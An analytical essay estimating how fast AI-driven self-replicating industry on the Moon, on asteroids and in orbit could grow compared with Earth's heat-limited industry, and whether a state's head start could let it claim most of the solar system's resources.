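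thequantummilkman describes several ways round this. The best is to use less of the planet. The Mercury plan allows nearly four kilograms for each square metre of collector, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. With collectors a hundred times lighter, the swarm would need one percent of the mass and under two percent of the energy. By the same formula, the job would then take about 14 years rather than 850 with Mercury kept at 2,000 degrees. Another way is to mine asteroids, which are small, cold and spread out, so they shed heat easily and material needs little energy to leave them. The whole asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but that is enough for thin collectors.

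### Starting from the economy on Earth

Other researchers start from existing factories and ask how fast they could multiply if AI and robots did all the work. The best-known attempt is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which Forethought labels a rough research note. The title refers to a period in which robots build more robots and factories, so that output doubles in years, months or less. The note uses two methods to estimate how fast this growth could be.

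The first estimate compares what factories produce in a year with the value of their buildings and equipment. In 2022 American manufacturers added value equal to about half that amount, so reinvesting all of it would double the stock in about two years. Forethought assumes that very capable AI would get two to four times as much from the same machines, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

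The second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot could pay for itself. A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six manual labourers, because it is quick and never stops, would earn about $240,000 a year and cover its cost in five months. But new factories are needed too, and building them in weeks would be extremely expensive, which raises the payback time to between one and two years. Removing the cost of human managers and engineers lowers it to about one year.

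Both methods use prices, but a factory's price does not include the mines, power stations and roads it relies on. AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* partly addresses this by using input-output tables, the government accounts of what each industry buys from the others. It still estimates that physical output would double roughly once a year in a fully automated economy. The agreement is encouraging, but the two estimates both assume that AI can do every job in the supply chain.

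Forethought also expects the doubling time to shrink, because firms learn to make things more cheaply as they make more of them. It guesses from the record of other industries that the robot population would double between one and five times before robots became twice as easy to make. It suggests a lower limit of days or weeks for the doubling time, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, and both animals have brains and bodies that can do complicated things.

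A fruit fly depends on warm air and food made by other organisms. The estimates for Earth similarly assume water, an atmosphere, existing suppliers and nearby repair crews. A seed factory on the Moon would have none of these, so a one-year doubling time on Earth is better read as a target for a mature space industry than as a forecast for a young one. Once the industry has its own mines and factories, it might well reach that rate, since it would have more sunlight and no local residents to oppose its expansion.

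### What would slow it down

Computer chips are the hardest thing to make. The machines that print the most advanced chips weigh around 180 tonnes each, nearly twice as much as NASA's seed, and a chip plant contains hundreds of other machines. A young space industry would therefore import its chips from Earth, and it could do so for quite a long time because chips are light. Metzger and colleagues estimate that landing one kilogram near the Moon's poles takes about four kilograms in low Earth orbit, so the world's launches in 2025 could have landed about 800 tonnes on the Moon. If chips make up a ten-thousandth of the industry's mass, 800 tonnes of chips a year would be enough for eight million tonnes of new machinery a year. A 100-tonne seed that doubled every year would reach that rate in about its seventeenth year.

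If the industry also had to import its motors, sensors and cameras, and these made up 1% of its mass, the same cargo would run out after ten or eleven years. Growth would then be linear, limited by the number of rockets. Launch capacity would probably rise, but it would have to double every year to sustain the earlier pace. This is why Metzger and colleagues insist that the industry must eventually reach full closure, with early chips much cruder than those made on Earth.

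A shortage of chemical elements is more likely to slow the growth of space industry than to stop it. Outside the ice in its polar craters, the Moon has very little hydrogen, carbon or nitrogen, which industry needs for plastics, seals and many chemical processes. Because the ice is limited, Metzger and colleagues want to move most of the industry to the asteroid belt as early as possible. Designers can also replace some scarce materials, for example by using aluminium wire instead of copper, and recycle most of their chemicals, but all of this takes time and extra equipment.

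Heat becomes a general limit only when growth is very fast. If making a kilogram of machinery takes 100 megajoules, an industry that doubles every month uses about 40 watts per kilogram of machines, and one that doubles every three days uses about 400. A square metre of surface at room temperature radiates about 460 watts from each side, so doubling every three days would require more than 0.4 square metres of radiator per kilogram of machinery, and the industry would have to make those radiators too. Doubling in months looks possible in a vacuum, but doubling in days looks very hard.

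Radiation damages solar cells and corrupts chips, and lunar dust is sharp and clings to everything. Metzger and colleagues did not model the damage to solar cells directly but relied on a large surplus of them. Wear delays a slow-growing industry more than a fast-growing one. If a tenth of the machines fail for good each year, an industry that would otherwise double every year takes fourteen months to double, and one that would otherwise double every five years takes eighteen years. A slow start is therefore fragile, and a seed with only one refinery stops producing if that refinery fails.

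Signals take about two and a half seconds to reach the Moon and return. Metzger and colleagues propose that operators work in a simulated copy of the site while robots on the Moon repeat their actions a moment later. Farther out, where the delay is too long for this, transformative AI would have to run the machines.

Missing know-how is a harder problem for AI. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, AI will probably speed up research least in areas that need slow or expensive experiments. Learning to smelt metal on the Moon requires such experiments. Simulations can rule out many bad designs, but they can't show how a bearing wears after a year in real lunar dust. Until parts can be made on the Moon, every redesign has to wait for a launch.

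### How far practice is from closure

On the Moon, people are still testing individual tools. Space Settlement Progress' *A vision for industry on the Moon* describes a field guide from LunA-10, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. The guide calls 2025 to 2030 an exploration age, when governments back one-off missions and each lander brings its own infrastructure.

In March 2025, Firefly's Blue Ghost lander set down upright on the Moon and tested a device that collects soil with bursts of gas. A few days later another company's lander, Athena, arrived near the south pole with a NASA drill meant to look for ice. The lander tipped over, and engineers could move the drill but not dig with it before the lander lost power about a day later. AstroForge launched a small probe towards an asteroid on the same rocket as Athena, but soon lost contact with the probe.

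Extraction has gone furthest on Mars, where an instrument on NASA's Perseverance rover made 122 grams of oxygen from the air over about two years. NASA's OSIRIS-REx mission brought back about 122 grams of rock from the asteroid Bennu in 2023. On Earth, the rocket company Blue Origin has made working solar cells from simulated lunar soil. This is a step towards closure, since power is the first thing a seed needs, but the company did it in a laboratory with full-sized equipment and people to fix it.

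Astronauts on the International Space Station have used a European printer to make small metal parts, and the company Varda has returned several capsules in which it processed drug ingredients in orbit. The metal and the ingredients came from Earth. Robots on Earth are improving faster than manufacturing in orbit. In 2025 a humanoid robot from the company Figure spent months loading sheet metal for welding at a BMW plant in South Carolina. The robot did one task, in a building designed around it and with technicians nearby, but a seed's robots would need to do hundreds of tasks and repair one another.

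No machine now working beyond the Earth contains a part made from local material, so closure in space is effectively zero. Transformative AI would speed up progress from there, perhaps by a lot, but the first copy would still take the longest to make because nobody will have done it before.

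## When could industry in space outweigh industry on Earth?

Robots that could build a factory on the Moon could build one more easily in Texas or Guangdong, because the Earth already has mines, ports, power stations and spare parts. Forethought estimates the world's stock of productive physical capital at about $400 trillion, and almost none of it is in space. Industry in space would have to overtake industry on Earth, which starts far ahead and would also grow faster with the same AI and robots.

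Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on outgrowing the world, suspects that one country could gain a decisive strategic advantage before space mattered. In the online exchange about space governance described earlier, he guessed that the Earth has enough room for growth to make this possible, so it is unclear that space adds much. The writer he was answering found this compelling but thought a head start in space could still matter later, because growth on Earth would eventually slow or reach a limit. By then, whoever had started first in space might be able to defend the best resources or shut others out. The writer's rough guess was that events on Earth would settle about 70% of who controls the long-term future, and events in the solar system nearly all the rest.

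Their disagreement turns on how much room the Earth has.

### How far industry can grow on Earth

Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. A warmer surface radiates more, so if people add heat, the planet warms until its losses match its gains. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use a simple energy balance that comes down to this:

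ΔT / T₀ = (1 + Q / F)^(1/4) − 1

Here Q is the extra heat, F is the sunlight the Earth absorbs (about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts) and T₀ is the average surface temperature (288 kelvin). If people added heat equal to 1% of F, the Earth would warm by about 0.7 °C according to the formula.

One percent of the sunlight Earth absorbs is 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts, about sixty times what people use today. Energy use would have to double about six times to reach that level. At 2% growth a year, the average since 1800 by Balbi and Lingam's figures, this would take about two centuries. An industry that doubled every year would take about six years.

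The formula probably underestimates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam checked it against climate simulations of the heat released in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while the simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. It also leaves out feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds. Climate scientists usually estimate that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, which traps nearly 4 watts per square metre, would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. At that rate, the 2.4 watts per square metre in this example would warm it by nearly 2 °C. Balbi and Lingam put the effect of the greenhouse gases people have added so far at 2.7 watts per square metre.

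The 1% level isn't a physical threshold, so this ceiling depends partly on what people will tolerate. By the same formula, another three doublings would warm the planet by about 6 °C, which some ecological models suggest is enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. Three more would raise the warming to about 38 °C, and the Earth could start losing its oceans. A government might offset some of the warming by reflecting sunlight, for example with fine particles in the upper atmosphere. But waste heat would also warm countries that got none of the benefit, and they would have reason to object long before the oceans were in danger.

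Solar panels on the ground add less heat than reactors do, because most of the sunlight they use would have warmed the Earth anyway. They add heat because they are darker than what they cover. Balbi and Lingam calculate that, on a planet as reflective as the Earth, perfectly black panels that used all the sunlight they absorbed would add heat equal to 30% of the energy they collect. Real panels turn about a fifth of the sunlight they absorb into electricity, so on pale desert sand they would add about one and a half units of heat for each unit of electricity, half of what a nuclear plant adds. Over dark seawater they would add very little.

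But solar power needs a lot of land. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) estimates that 100 gigawatts of solar-powered data centres would take 5,000 to 10,000 square kilometres. At that density, solar farms on a tenth of the world's land, about as much as people now use for crops, would supply seven to fifteen times present energy use, which is only three or four doublings. Reaching the 1% heat ceiling with such farms would take 40% to 80% of all land.

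The oceans have more room. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that a hundredfold increase would take less than 2% of the oceans, but it counts nearly all the sunlight that falls on them. With panels that are 20% efficient, a sixtyfold increase would take about 9% of the oceans, an area slightly larger than Africa, and everything would have to be built to survive storms and salt. Asimov Press' *The Sunlight Budget of Earth* suggests that people may one day have to choose between wild plants and food, but not because they run out of sunlight. Industry would probably also run short of convenient places to collect sunlight well before it ran short of sunlight.

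Minerals look less restrictive. A cubic kilometre of ordinary rock contains more than a hundred million tonnes of iron and even more aluminium. Copper is much scarcer, with known reserves of about a billion tonnes. Mines produce about 23 million tonnes a year, and at sixty times that rate the reserves would last less than nine months. But reserves grow as prices rise, and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so such shortages would probably slow growth on Earth without stopping it. The lack of carbon and nitrogen would probably have a similar effect on the Moon.

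Permits already slow industrial growth on Earth. According to Forethought, a new data centre in many American regions can wait up to five years for a connection to the power grid, and by mid-2025 local opposition had blocked or delayed an estimated $98 billion of projects. But the company xAI got a data centre in Memphis running in 122 days by bringing its own gas turbines. A government that thought it was in a race for world dominance could waive most of these rules, and some governments would do so sooner than others. Permits are therefore more likely to affect which country leads on Earth than how large industry on Earth can become.

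These limits leave room for industry on Earth to double about three to nine times, depending on where the energy comes from and how much warming people accept. An industry that keeps doubling must eventually expand into space. The blog Do the Math calculates that if energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would match the entire output of the Sun within 1,400 years. If energy use doubled every year, that would take 44 years.

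### A worked example

Suppose that industry on Earth uses 2 × 10¹³ watts, the total rate at which people use energy today, and that a seed industry in space uses 10⁹ watts (one gigawatt) and can make all its own parts. If its solar panels are 20% efficient and weigh one kilogram per square metre, the panels alone would weigh about 3,700 tonnes, more than the world launched in 2025. Industry on Earth would start out 20,000 times larger, a gap of a little over fourteen doublings.

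If both double every year, the ratio stays at 20,000 to one.

If the seed doubles every year and industry on Earth doubles every two years, the seed gains one doubling every two years and catches up after about 29 years. But by then industry on Earth would be using more than twice the power of all the sunlight that reaches the planet, so its growth would have hit a limit long before.

If industry on Earth grows until it reaches the heat ceiling of 1.2 × 10¹⁵ watts and then stops, the seed needs about twenty doublings to match it. At one doubling a year, that takes twenty years, whether Earth reaches its ceiling in year six or year eighteen.

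| Space industry doubles every | Years to match Earth's industry as it is today | Years to match Earth's industry at the heat ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 10 |
| 1 year | 14 | 20 |
| 2 years | 29 | 40 |
| 5 years | 71 | 101 |

The doubling time in space again matters most. A ceiling ten times higher would delay the crossover by only a little more than three doublings. Any time spent before the seed can make all its own parts delays the crossover by the same amount. If engineers needed fifteen years to reach that point, the crossover in the one-year case would come after 35 years.

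This supports Davidson's main point. An industry on Earth that doubles every year reaches the ceiling in six years. In that time, a seed in space growing at the same speed reaches about 60 gigawatts, one twenty-thousandth as much. Industry on Earth will therefore decide any contest that is settled within those six years.

There may also be enough room for growth on Earth for one country to pull far ahead. Suppose a leader has half the world's industry, and total industry grows sixtyfold and then stops. If no one else grows, the leader ends with 99%, the share that Forethought's essay uses as its test of outgrowing the world. If the others grow twelvefold, the leader ends with 90%. But Davidson's "so many orders of magnitude" overstates the room for growth if he means energy, because the heat ceiling allows less than two. The leader would need nearly all of the remaining room and would have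 to hold its rivals back while it grew.

In the same exchange, the writer suggested that a weaker country could turn to space while the leader was busy on Earth, and overtake it later. This is unlikely to work on its own, because the leader could catch up quickly. When the weaker country's seed reached 60 gigawatts, the leader could match it by launching more than 200,000 tonnes of panels, about seventy times what the world launched in 2025. An industry sixty times the size of today's could probably do that within a year, or sooner if it made space a priority. The plan has a better chance if the leader fails to notice, or if the weaker country can take sites that the leader then cannot have.

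A growing space industry would overtake industry on Earth long before it captured much of the Sun's output. In the one-year case, the seed would take about 48 years to capture 0.1% of that output, nearly three decades after overtaking industry on Earth. The writer's claim that 0.1% of a Dyson swarm would generate 700 million times more energy than the Earth is wrong. Collectors that caught 0.1% of the Sun's output would receive about 2 million times the sunlight that reaches the Earth, or about 20 billion times the energy people use. The figure of 700 million is about right for a complete swarm with one-third efficient panels, compared with the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

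### Computing in orbit

Data centres are the only energy-hungry industry that companies are now trying to move off the Earth. On 25 November 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses the radio links of American satellites, approved SpaceX's plan for up to a million data-centre satellites. According to Smith's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026), the company must launch one by November 2033, a tenth by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Szondy's *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* (2026) describes each satellite as 70 to 75 metres across, with a peak power of up to 250 kilowatts. A million of them would have a combined peak power of up to about 250 gigawatts, a little over 1% of the average rate at which people use energy.

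SpaceX's application called this a "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers*, 2026). The term, from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, refers to a civilisation that uses all the power of its star. Reaching that level from 250 gigawatts would take another fifty doublings.

Computing suits orbit better than other industries do because its product weighs nothing, and sending a question to an AI model in low orbit adds only a few milliseconds. The equipment is also worth a lot for its weight. Forethought's figures imply that one gigawatt of orbital data centre weighs around 44,000 tonnes and contains $25.6 billion of computing hardware, or nearly $600 per kilogram. Launch at $100 per kilogram would add about a sixth to the hardware cost. An aluminium smelter in orbit would have to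 bring up its ore and send down metal that sells for about $3 per kilogram.

In return, industry in orbit gets steady sunlight. A satellite can circle the Earth above the line between day and night and almost never enter the Earth's shadow, so a solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. It also needs hardly any batteries. The operator avoids waiting for a grid connection, and deals with a few federal agencies instead of separate local authorities for each site.

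Forethought compared the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Data centre | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, off the grid | $36.8–42.5 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

The two cheaper orbital cases also assume lighter equipment. Forethought puts today's launch cost at about $1,500 per kilogram, less than half of what a customer pays for a full Falcon 9, so even the most expensive orbital case depends on launch costs falling to a sixth of today's level. The computing hardware costs the same in orbit as on Earth. In the best case, the total cost in orbit is about 18% lower than the cheapest option on Earth, a saving that would be worth a great deal to a company but would not drive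 its rivals out of business.

There is still very little computing hardware in orbit. By May 2026, Starcloud, an American start-up, had launched one 60-kilogram test satellite with a single advanced Nvidia chip. China's Three-Body Computing Constellation had twelve working satellites, which had run an Alibaba language model. Shi and Christensen (2026), in *To ODC or not to ODC*, list much larger plans, with 88,000 satellites for Starcloud, 51,600 for Blue Origin and 2,800 for Three-Body. The published design for Google's Project Suncatcher has 81. Another Chinese firm, Beijing Orbital Twilight Technology, plans only 16 but reportedly has $8.4 billion in credit lines. The University of Virginia's National Security Data and Policy Institute sees Three-Body as part of a Chinese military and intelligence strategy, so cost may not decide whether China builds it.

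Sceptics of orbital data centres have several good arguments. SpaceX warned investors of "significant technical complexity and unproven technologies" in the filing for its share sale, as Shi and Christensen point out. Amazon, a competitor, called SpaceX's effort a "lofty ambition rather than a real plan", according to the Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026). Nobody can replace a failed chip in orbit. If 9% fail each year, as in one large cluster that Meta runs on the ground, an orbital data centre loses 38% of its computing power in five years. Forethought's cost estimates allow for this loss.

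Forethought estimates that cooling in a vacuum, which people often assume is the fatal problem, would make up 2% to 5% of the cost with light carbon-fibre radiators, though nobody has flown any like them at this scale. With radiators no better than those of the International Space Station, cooling would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, which would rule out the most expensive orbital case. At $50 per kilogram, it would add only $1.7 billion per gigawatt.

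The links between satellites are a harder limit to overcome. Training a large AI model requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, and today's links are far too slow for that. Orbital data centres would therefore probably begin with inference, which means running trained models.

Rockets are the largest obstacle. When Forethought wrote, American regulators had approved sites for 145 Starship launches a year, enough to put up about half a gigawatt. At that rate, SpaceX would need 500 years to launch its 250 gigawatts, and would have to replace each satellite about every five years. In November 2026 the company caught Starship's upper stage at the launch tower for the first time, but the booster had exploded the day before.

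In Forethought's slow scenario, data centres in orbit use about 4 gigawatts in 2031, compared with perhaps 100 gigawatts for new data centres on Earth by 2030. In its fast scenario, those in orbit use up to 100 gigawatts by the end of 2030, after more than 10,000 launches in one year. Forethought thinks orbit is unlikely to hold a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could take much of the new capacity built during the 2030s. This forecast leaves out transformative AI, which would raise demand for computing and speed up engineering.

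None of this would start the growth in the worked example, because data-centre satellites cannot make more satellites. Every kilogram comes from Earth, so the fleet can grow only as fast as factories on the ground build satellites and rockets. But the same rockets could carry cargo to the Moon. A Starship could land about 100 tonnes there, and would need perhaps ten tanker flights to refuel it in orbit. Landing the 5,000 tonnes in the opening scenario would therefore take about 550 launches, or about three weeks at 10,000 flights a year.

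## Would the first to start end up with most of the solar system's resources?

If several states could land a self-replicating industry on the Moon or an asteroid, the advantage of landing first would depend mainly on how fast the industry grows.

### What a head start is worth

Suppose two states land identical seeds, each of mass S. The follower lands L years after the leader, and both industries double every T years. When the leader's industry is t years old, its mass is S × 2^(t/T), while the follower's is S × 2^((t−L)/T). Dividing one by the other gives

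ratio = 2^(L/T)

The ratio between the two industries depends only on the length of the lead, counted in doublings. The size of the seed and the time since landing cancel out, so the ratio stays the same for as long as both industries grow at this rate.

| Lead | Doubling every 2 years | Every year | Every 6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 8 |
| 1 year | 1.4 | 2 | 4 | 4,096 |
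| 3 years | 2.8 | 8 | 64 | 69 billion |

A one-gigawatt seed that doubled every year would need nearly sixty years to use the Sun's whole output. If two states started a year apart and nothing else interfered, the leader would get two-thirds of the sunlight and the follower one-third. The follower's share would be about six trillion times the energy people use today. If both doubled every month, with the same one-year gap, they would be using all the sunlight in less than five years and the follower would get about one part in 4,000.

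A follower can close the gap by landing a bigger seed or by growing faster. If industry doubles every year, a state that is one year late needs a seed only twice as heavy as the leader's. If it doubles every month, the follower needs a seed 4,096 times as heavy, or about 20 million tonnes to match a 5,000-tonne seed. A follower whose industry doubled every eleven months, while the leader's doubled every twelve, would make up a one-year lag in twelve years and a five-year lag in sixty. In a slow race, a small difference in engineering therefore matters more than several years' head start, but a fast race would be over before that difference had much effect.

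### When growth itself speeds up

Steady doubling is the cautious assumption. In his essay on outgrowing the world, Davidson argues that AI able to do all work would make growth accelerate. Output could then buy more labour in the form of chips and robots, and the extra labour would produce more output. He illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start and k is a constant that sets the pace. The equation describes an economy whose growth rate is proportional to its size, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. Output would become infinite at time 1/(kY₀), which cannot happen. The equation can only describe growth until some physical limit takes over.

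Suppose the leader starts out twice as large as the follower. Halfway to the moment when its output would become infinite, the leader is three times as large as the follower. Nine-tenths of the way there, it is eleven times as large, and at 99% it is 101 times as large. By then the leader has grown a hundredfold, while the follower has not quite doubled.

If both countries move along the same curve and one is L years behind, the ratio between them is however much the leader has grown in the last L years. This is the simpler formula, 2^(L/T), with the doubling time T averaged over those years as it shrinks. A one-year lead makes the leader twice as large while industry doubles every year, and 4,096 times as large if the doubling time falls to a month. For industry in space, the fastest growth rate that machines can sustain would therefore matter more than the rate at which they begin. Heat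 makes doubling in days very hard, so the gap could not widen forever.

Davidson estimates that output would eventually have to double every couple of years for one country to produce nearly all of the world's output. He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth that much.

### Outgrowing everyone else

Davidson considers four objections to the idea that the largest economy would simply run away from the rest.

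Because countries trade, their growth depends on the size of their trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if all other countries traded with one another, their bloc would be three times as large and would outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks a country that led in AI could reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

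No country makes everything it needs. Chips are the clearest case, since making them depends on firms in many countries. A sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third, but a leader with more than half of world output would still have more than half afterwards. It could use the threat of ending trade to get a deal that let it keep pulling ahead, or it could withdraw from trade slowly. If output doubled every year or faster, the loss would be brief. Davidson is not convinced by the objection that dependence on trade would hold the leader back.

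Davidson finds the problem of copying much harder to answer. He expects that most manufacturing after transformative AI would by default take place outside the leading country, because most factories and workers are already elsewhere. American AI might direct workers in a German factory as they built the first self-replicating robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making very profitable sales. Davidson thinks a small group that had seized power might do so, as might an alliance that extended today's export controls on chips to outgrow authoritarian rivals.

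In an online discussion of the essay, one critic argued that people would copy at human speed while AI invented at perhaps a hundred times that speed, so followers might be unable to close a six-month lead. Davidson answered that other countries would have capable AI too, and that it would speed up copying as much as inventing. He conceded that a six-month lead might be enough if AI improved very abruptly. They disagree largely about how good the followers' AI would be, which nobody can yet measure.

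The last objection is that people might refuse to band together if they foresee that their own group could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 can band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that within a single country the government could stop any group from breaking away.

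Two of these objections apply differently in space. The argument about German factories depends on industry already existing all over the world, and the Moon has none. Whoever lands the machines owns the whole chain from mine to factory, and rivals cannot buy a machine to take apart unless the owner sells one. Copying should therefore be slower, although spies could still reach the designs on computers on Earth. Self-sufficiency is a much bigger problem at first, because a young space industry needs chips and motors from Earth, and any country that supplies them has leverage over it. It may later become a smaller problem, because a mature industry that made all its own parts would need no trade.

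### Claiming what nobody owns

Davidson also argues that, even without acceleration, a country could use a temporary lead to take things nobody yet controls, such as the high seas, patents and, above all, the sunlight that misses the Earth. A country that held more than 99.9% of the solar system's resources could plausibly go on to control whatever lies beyond it.

It is unclear whether a country could take 99% of the solar system's resources without already having 99% of world output. Davidson says a country with 60% of output might well get only 60% of the new resources, especially if other countries saw what was coming and resisted. He suggests the leader might calm them by promising to respect their sovereignty, but does not say how it could make the promise credible. If countries claimed resources in proportion to their output, the leader would only preserve its lead. Creating dominance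 would therefore require some winner-takes-all feature, which Davidson thinks is plausible but admits he has not shown to exist.

Suppose every state puts the same fraction of its output into seeds, and all the seeds double at the same rate. The table, calculated with the head-start formula, shows how many doublings early one state would have to start to end up with 90% or 99% of the solar system's resources.

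| Leader's share of all seeds | Head start for 90% | Head start for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.3 doublings | 9.8 doublings |
| 25% | 4.8 | 8.2 |
| 60% | 2.6 | 6.0 |
| 85% | 0.7 | 4.1 |

A country with a quarter of world output would need a lead of nearly five years to reach 90% if industry doubled every year, or about five months if it doubled every month. The last row matches the American share of the mass launched in 2025. If that share carried over to seeds, a lead of eight months would be enough to reach 90% if industry doubled every year. But that share might not last, because rivals who thought the solar system was at stake would build more rockets.

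### A race around the Sun

An online exchange about space governance contains the most specific case that whoever started a Dyson swarm first would come to control the Sun's energy. The argument adapts Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, using asteroids instead of Mercury.

A first mover would have about five times as much energy as its rival some 36 years into construction, according to the writer's unpublished model. A fivefold gap is 2.3 doublings. The swarm in the Mercury plan doubles roughly every eight months, so at that pace a head start of about a year and a half would produce the same gap. The gap therefore follows from steady growth and is not evidence of a special advantage to being first in space. The follower would have a sixth of the two rivals' combined energy. The writer suggests that the leader could then destroy the follower with lasers or missiles but admits that it is unclear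 how.

The writer also argues that catching up would become ruinously expensive. At the assumed growth rate, the first mover's collectors would cover 80 times their original area after four years, so a rival would have to spend 80 times as much to match them. If the leader had spent $500 million, the rival would need $40 billion. The writer concludes that nobody could afford this, but $40 billion is about what Forethought estimates for building and running a one-gigawatt data centre on Earth for five years, and a government that believed it was about to lose the solar system would surely pay it. The rival would also be buying a later and better design. Time is a more serious problem, as the writer recognises, because a rival might not be able to build and launch that much equipment quickly enough. The cost would also become prohibitive if the rival waited much longer. At the same growth rate,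 matching the leader after ten years would take about $29 trillion.

Concealment could produce such a delay. The writer imagines a first mover that pretends to be an asteroid miner. Its collectors would be only millimetres thick and turned edge-on to the Earth, or they would sit on the far side of the Sun. If anyone noticed them, the owner could say they powered the mine. The writer gives this only about a 20% chance of working, and thinks it would not work for long.

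Even that may be generous. If the swarm began with Armstrong and Sandberg's one square kilometre of panels, eighty times as much would yield about 240 gigawatts, roughly 1% of the energy people use. Almost all of this would end up as heat. A dark asteroid 300 metres across, as far from the Sun as the Earth is, gives off about 100 megawatts, and infrared telescopes have found many of that size. Observers could therefore compare the heat coming from a supposed mine with what a mine would need. Another reader in the exchange objected that nobody has most of the technology yet, and that developing it would take a research effort larger than the Apollo programme, which would be hard to hide. A state might still hide its work for a year or two if nobody was looking, but the work would be small, and rivals would discover it while they could still respond.

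The writer's most original claim is about shading. A collector nearer the Sun takes light from any collector behind it, so rivals would keep moving inwards until their materials could no longer stand the heat, and the one with the best design might win everything. The geometry supports part of this. An inner swarm that covers a fraction of the sky around the Sun removes, on average, the same fraction of the light from everyone outside it. The outer swarm would lose only 0.1% of its power at 0.1% coverage, but half at 50%. Shading would therefore not decide who wins until someone had built a large part of a complete swarm.

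Building the swarm closer to the Sun also takes less material but exposes the equipment to more heat. At a tenth of the Earth's distance from the Sun, a complete swarm needs only a hundredth of the area required at the Earth's distance. But a flat black sheet there would reach about 770 °C, hot enough to melt aluminium and far too hot for ordinary solar cells.

Shading is a reason to expect one winner, but the winner doesn't have to be the first to start. A state that had spent thirty years building a swarm at Mercury's distance from the sun could lose its light to a latecomer with collectors that survived closer in. Early builders might prevent this by occupying the inner orbits or attacking anyone who tried to build there, and at that point the contest would be military.

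The critical reader who thought the writer's construction times too slow also objected that a state able to build self-replicating industry in space can build it on the ground too, and that every state with the technology would be racing to grow. In this reader's view, a one-year gap would be so damaging that no capable state would let itself fall that far behind. This is a good reason to doubt that a rival would knowingly wait. It is weaker if only one state has the technology, which is when a first mover matters most.

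Materials and sites may be easier to monopolise than sunlight. Only a few ridges near the Moon's poles get sunlight nearly all the time, and some of them are close to craters that hold ice. An early arrival could occupy the best of them with a few machines. Later, a swarm of thin collectors built from the asteroid belt would use a large part of the belt's mass, so a state that controlled most of the large asteroids could limit what others built. The writer's own scenario for a single winner depends on this kind of control, with one or two asteroid-mining companies gathering claims and equipment and turning them into a five-year lead. If industrial capacity doubles every eight months, it grows about 180-fold in five years.

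### Do early leads last?

The head-start formula assumes that the follower never gains on the leader. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) examines when that is likely for two blocs competing in AI. His model does not include space, but the conditions he identifies apply to any industry that reinvests its earnings.

Sytsma tracks the gaps between the blocs in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it, and in the hardware they have to run it. Each gap tends to close by itself as the follower copies and invests. But the gaps also feed one another, because wider use yields data that improve the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. If there is plenty of hardware and AI does not directly speed up its own improvement, the lead grows when

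βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves AI, and ρ is how strongly better AI widens use. The two λ terms are the rates at which the gaps in quality and use close on their own. In one of Sytsma's examples, both feedbacks are 0.9 and both closing rates are 0.2 a year, so the left side is 0.81, the right side is 0.04, and the lead grows. In another, the feedbacks are 0.05 and 0.1 and both closing rates are 0.25, so the left side is 0.005, the right side is 0.0625, and the lead disappears.

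Sytsma then ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The lead faded in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, and 96% of those cases involved AI that sped up its own improvement. In nearly all of the other 4%, the leader spent its extra income on more hardware.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose to sample, so they are not the odds of divergence in the real world. In this model, any run in which AI speeds up its own improvement diverges, and that happens across five-eighths of the range he sampled for that effect. More than 60% of the runs were therefore almost certain to diverge whatever the other numbers were. Sytsma presents the results as patterns in the model, and he had no historical evidence for several of the ranges.

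A more robust result is that a longer head start made the gaps larger but hardly changed whether they lasted. Sytsma varied the head start from three months to two years, and the lead faded in about 20% of runs whatever its length. With investment that responds quickly, the share of runs that reached a hundredfold gap rose from 46% to 62% as the head start grew.

A follower that obtained the leader's designs could double its space industry as fast as the leader. By the head-start formula, the ratio between their sizes would then stop widening but would not shrink. To catch up, the follower would have to grow faster than the leader or wait for it to run into a limit. On Earth, countries such as Japan caught up partly because they could adopt existing technology while the leading economies grew slowly at the technological frontier. A space industry that is still copying itself would not slow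 down in this way until it ran short of sunlight, materials or places to lose heat.

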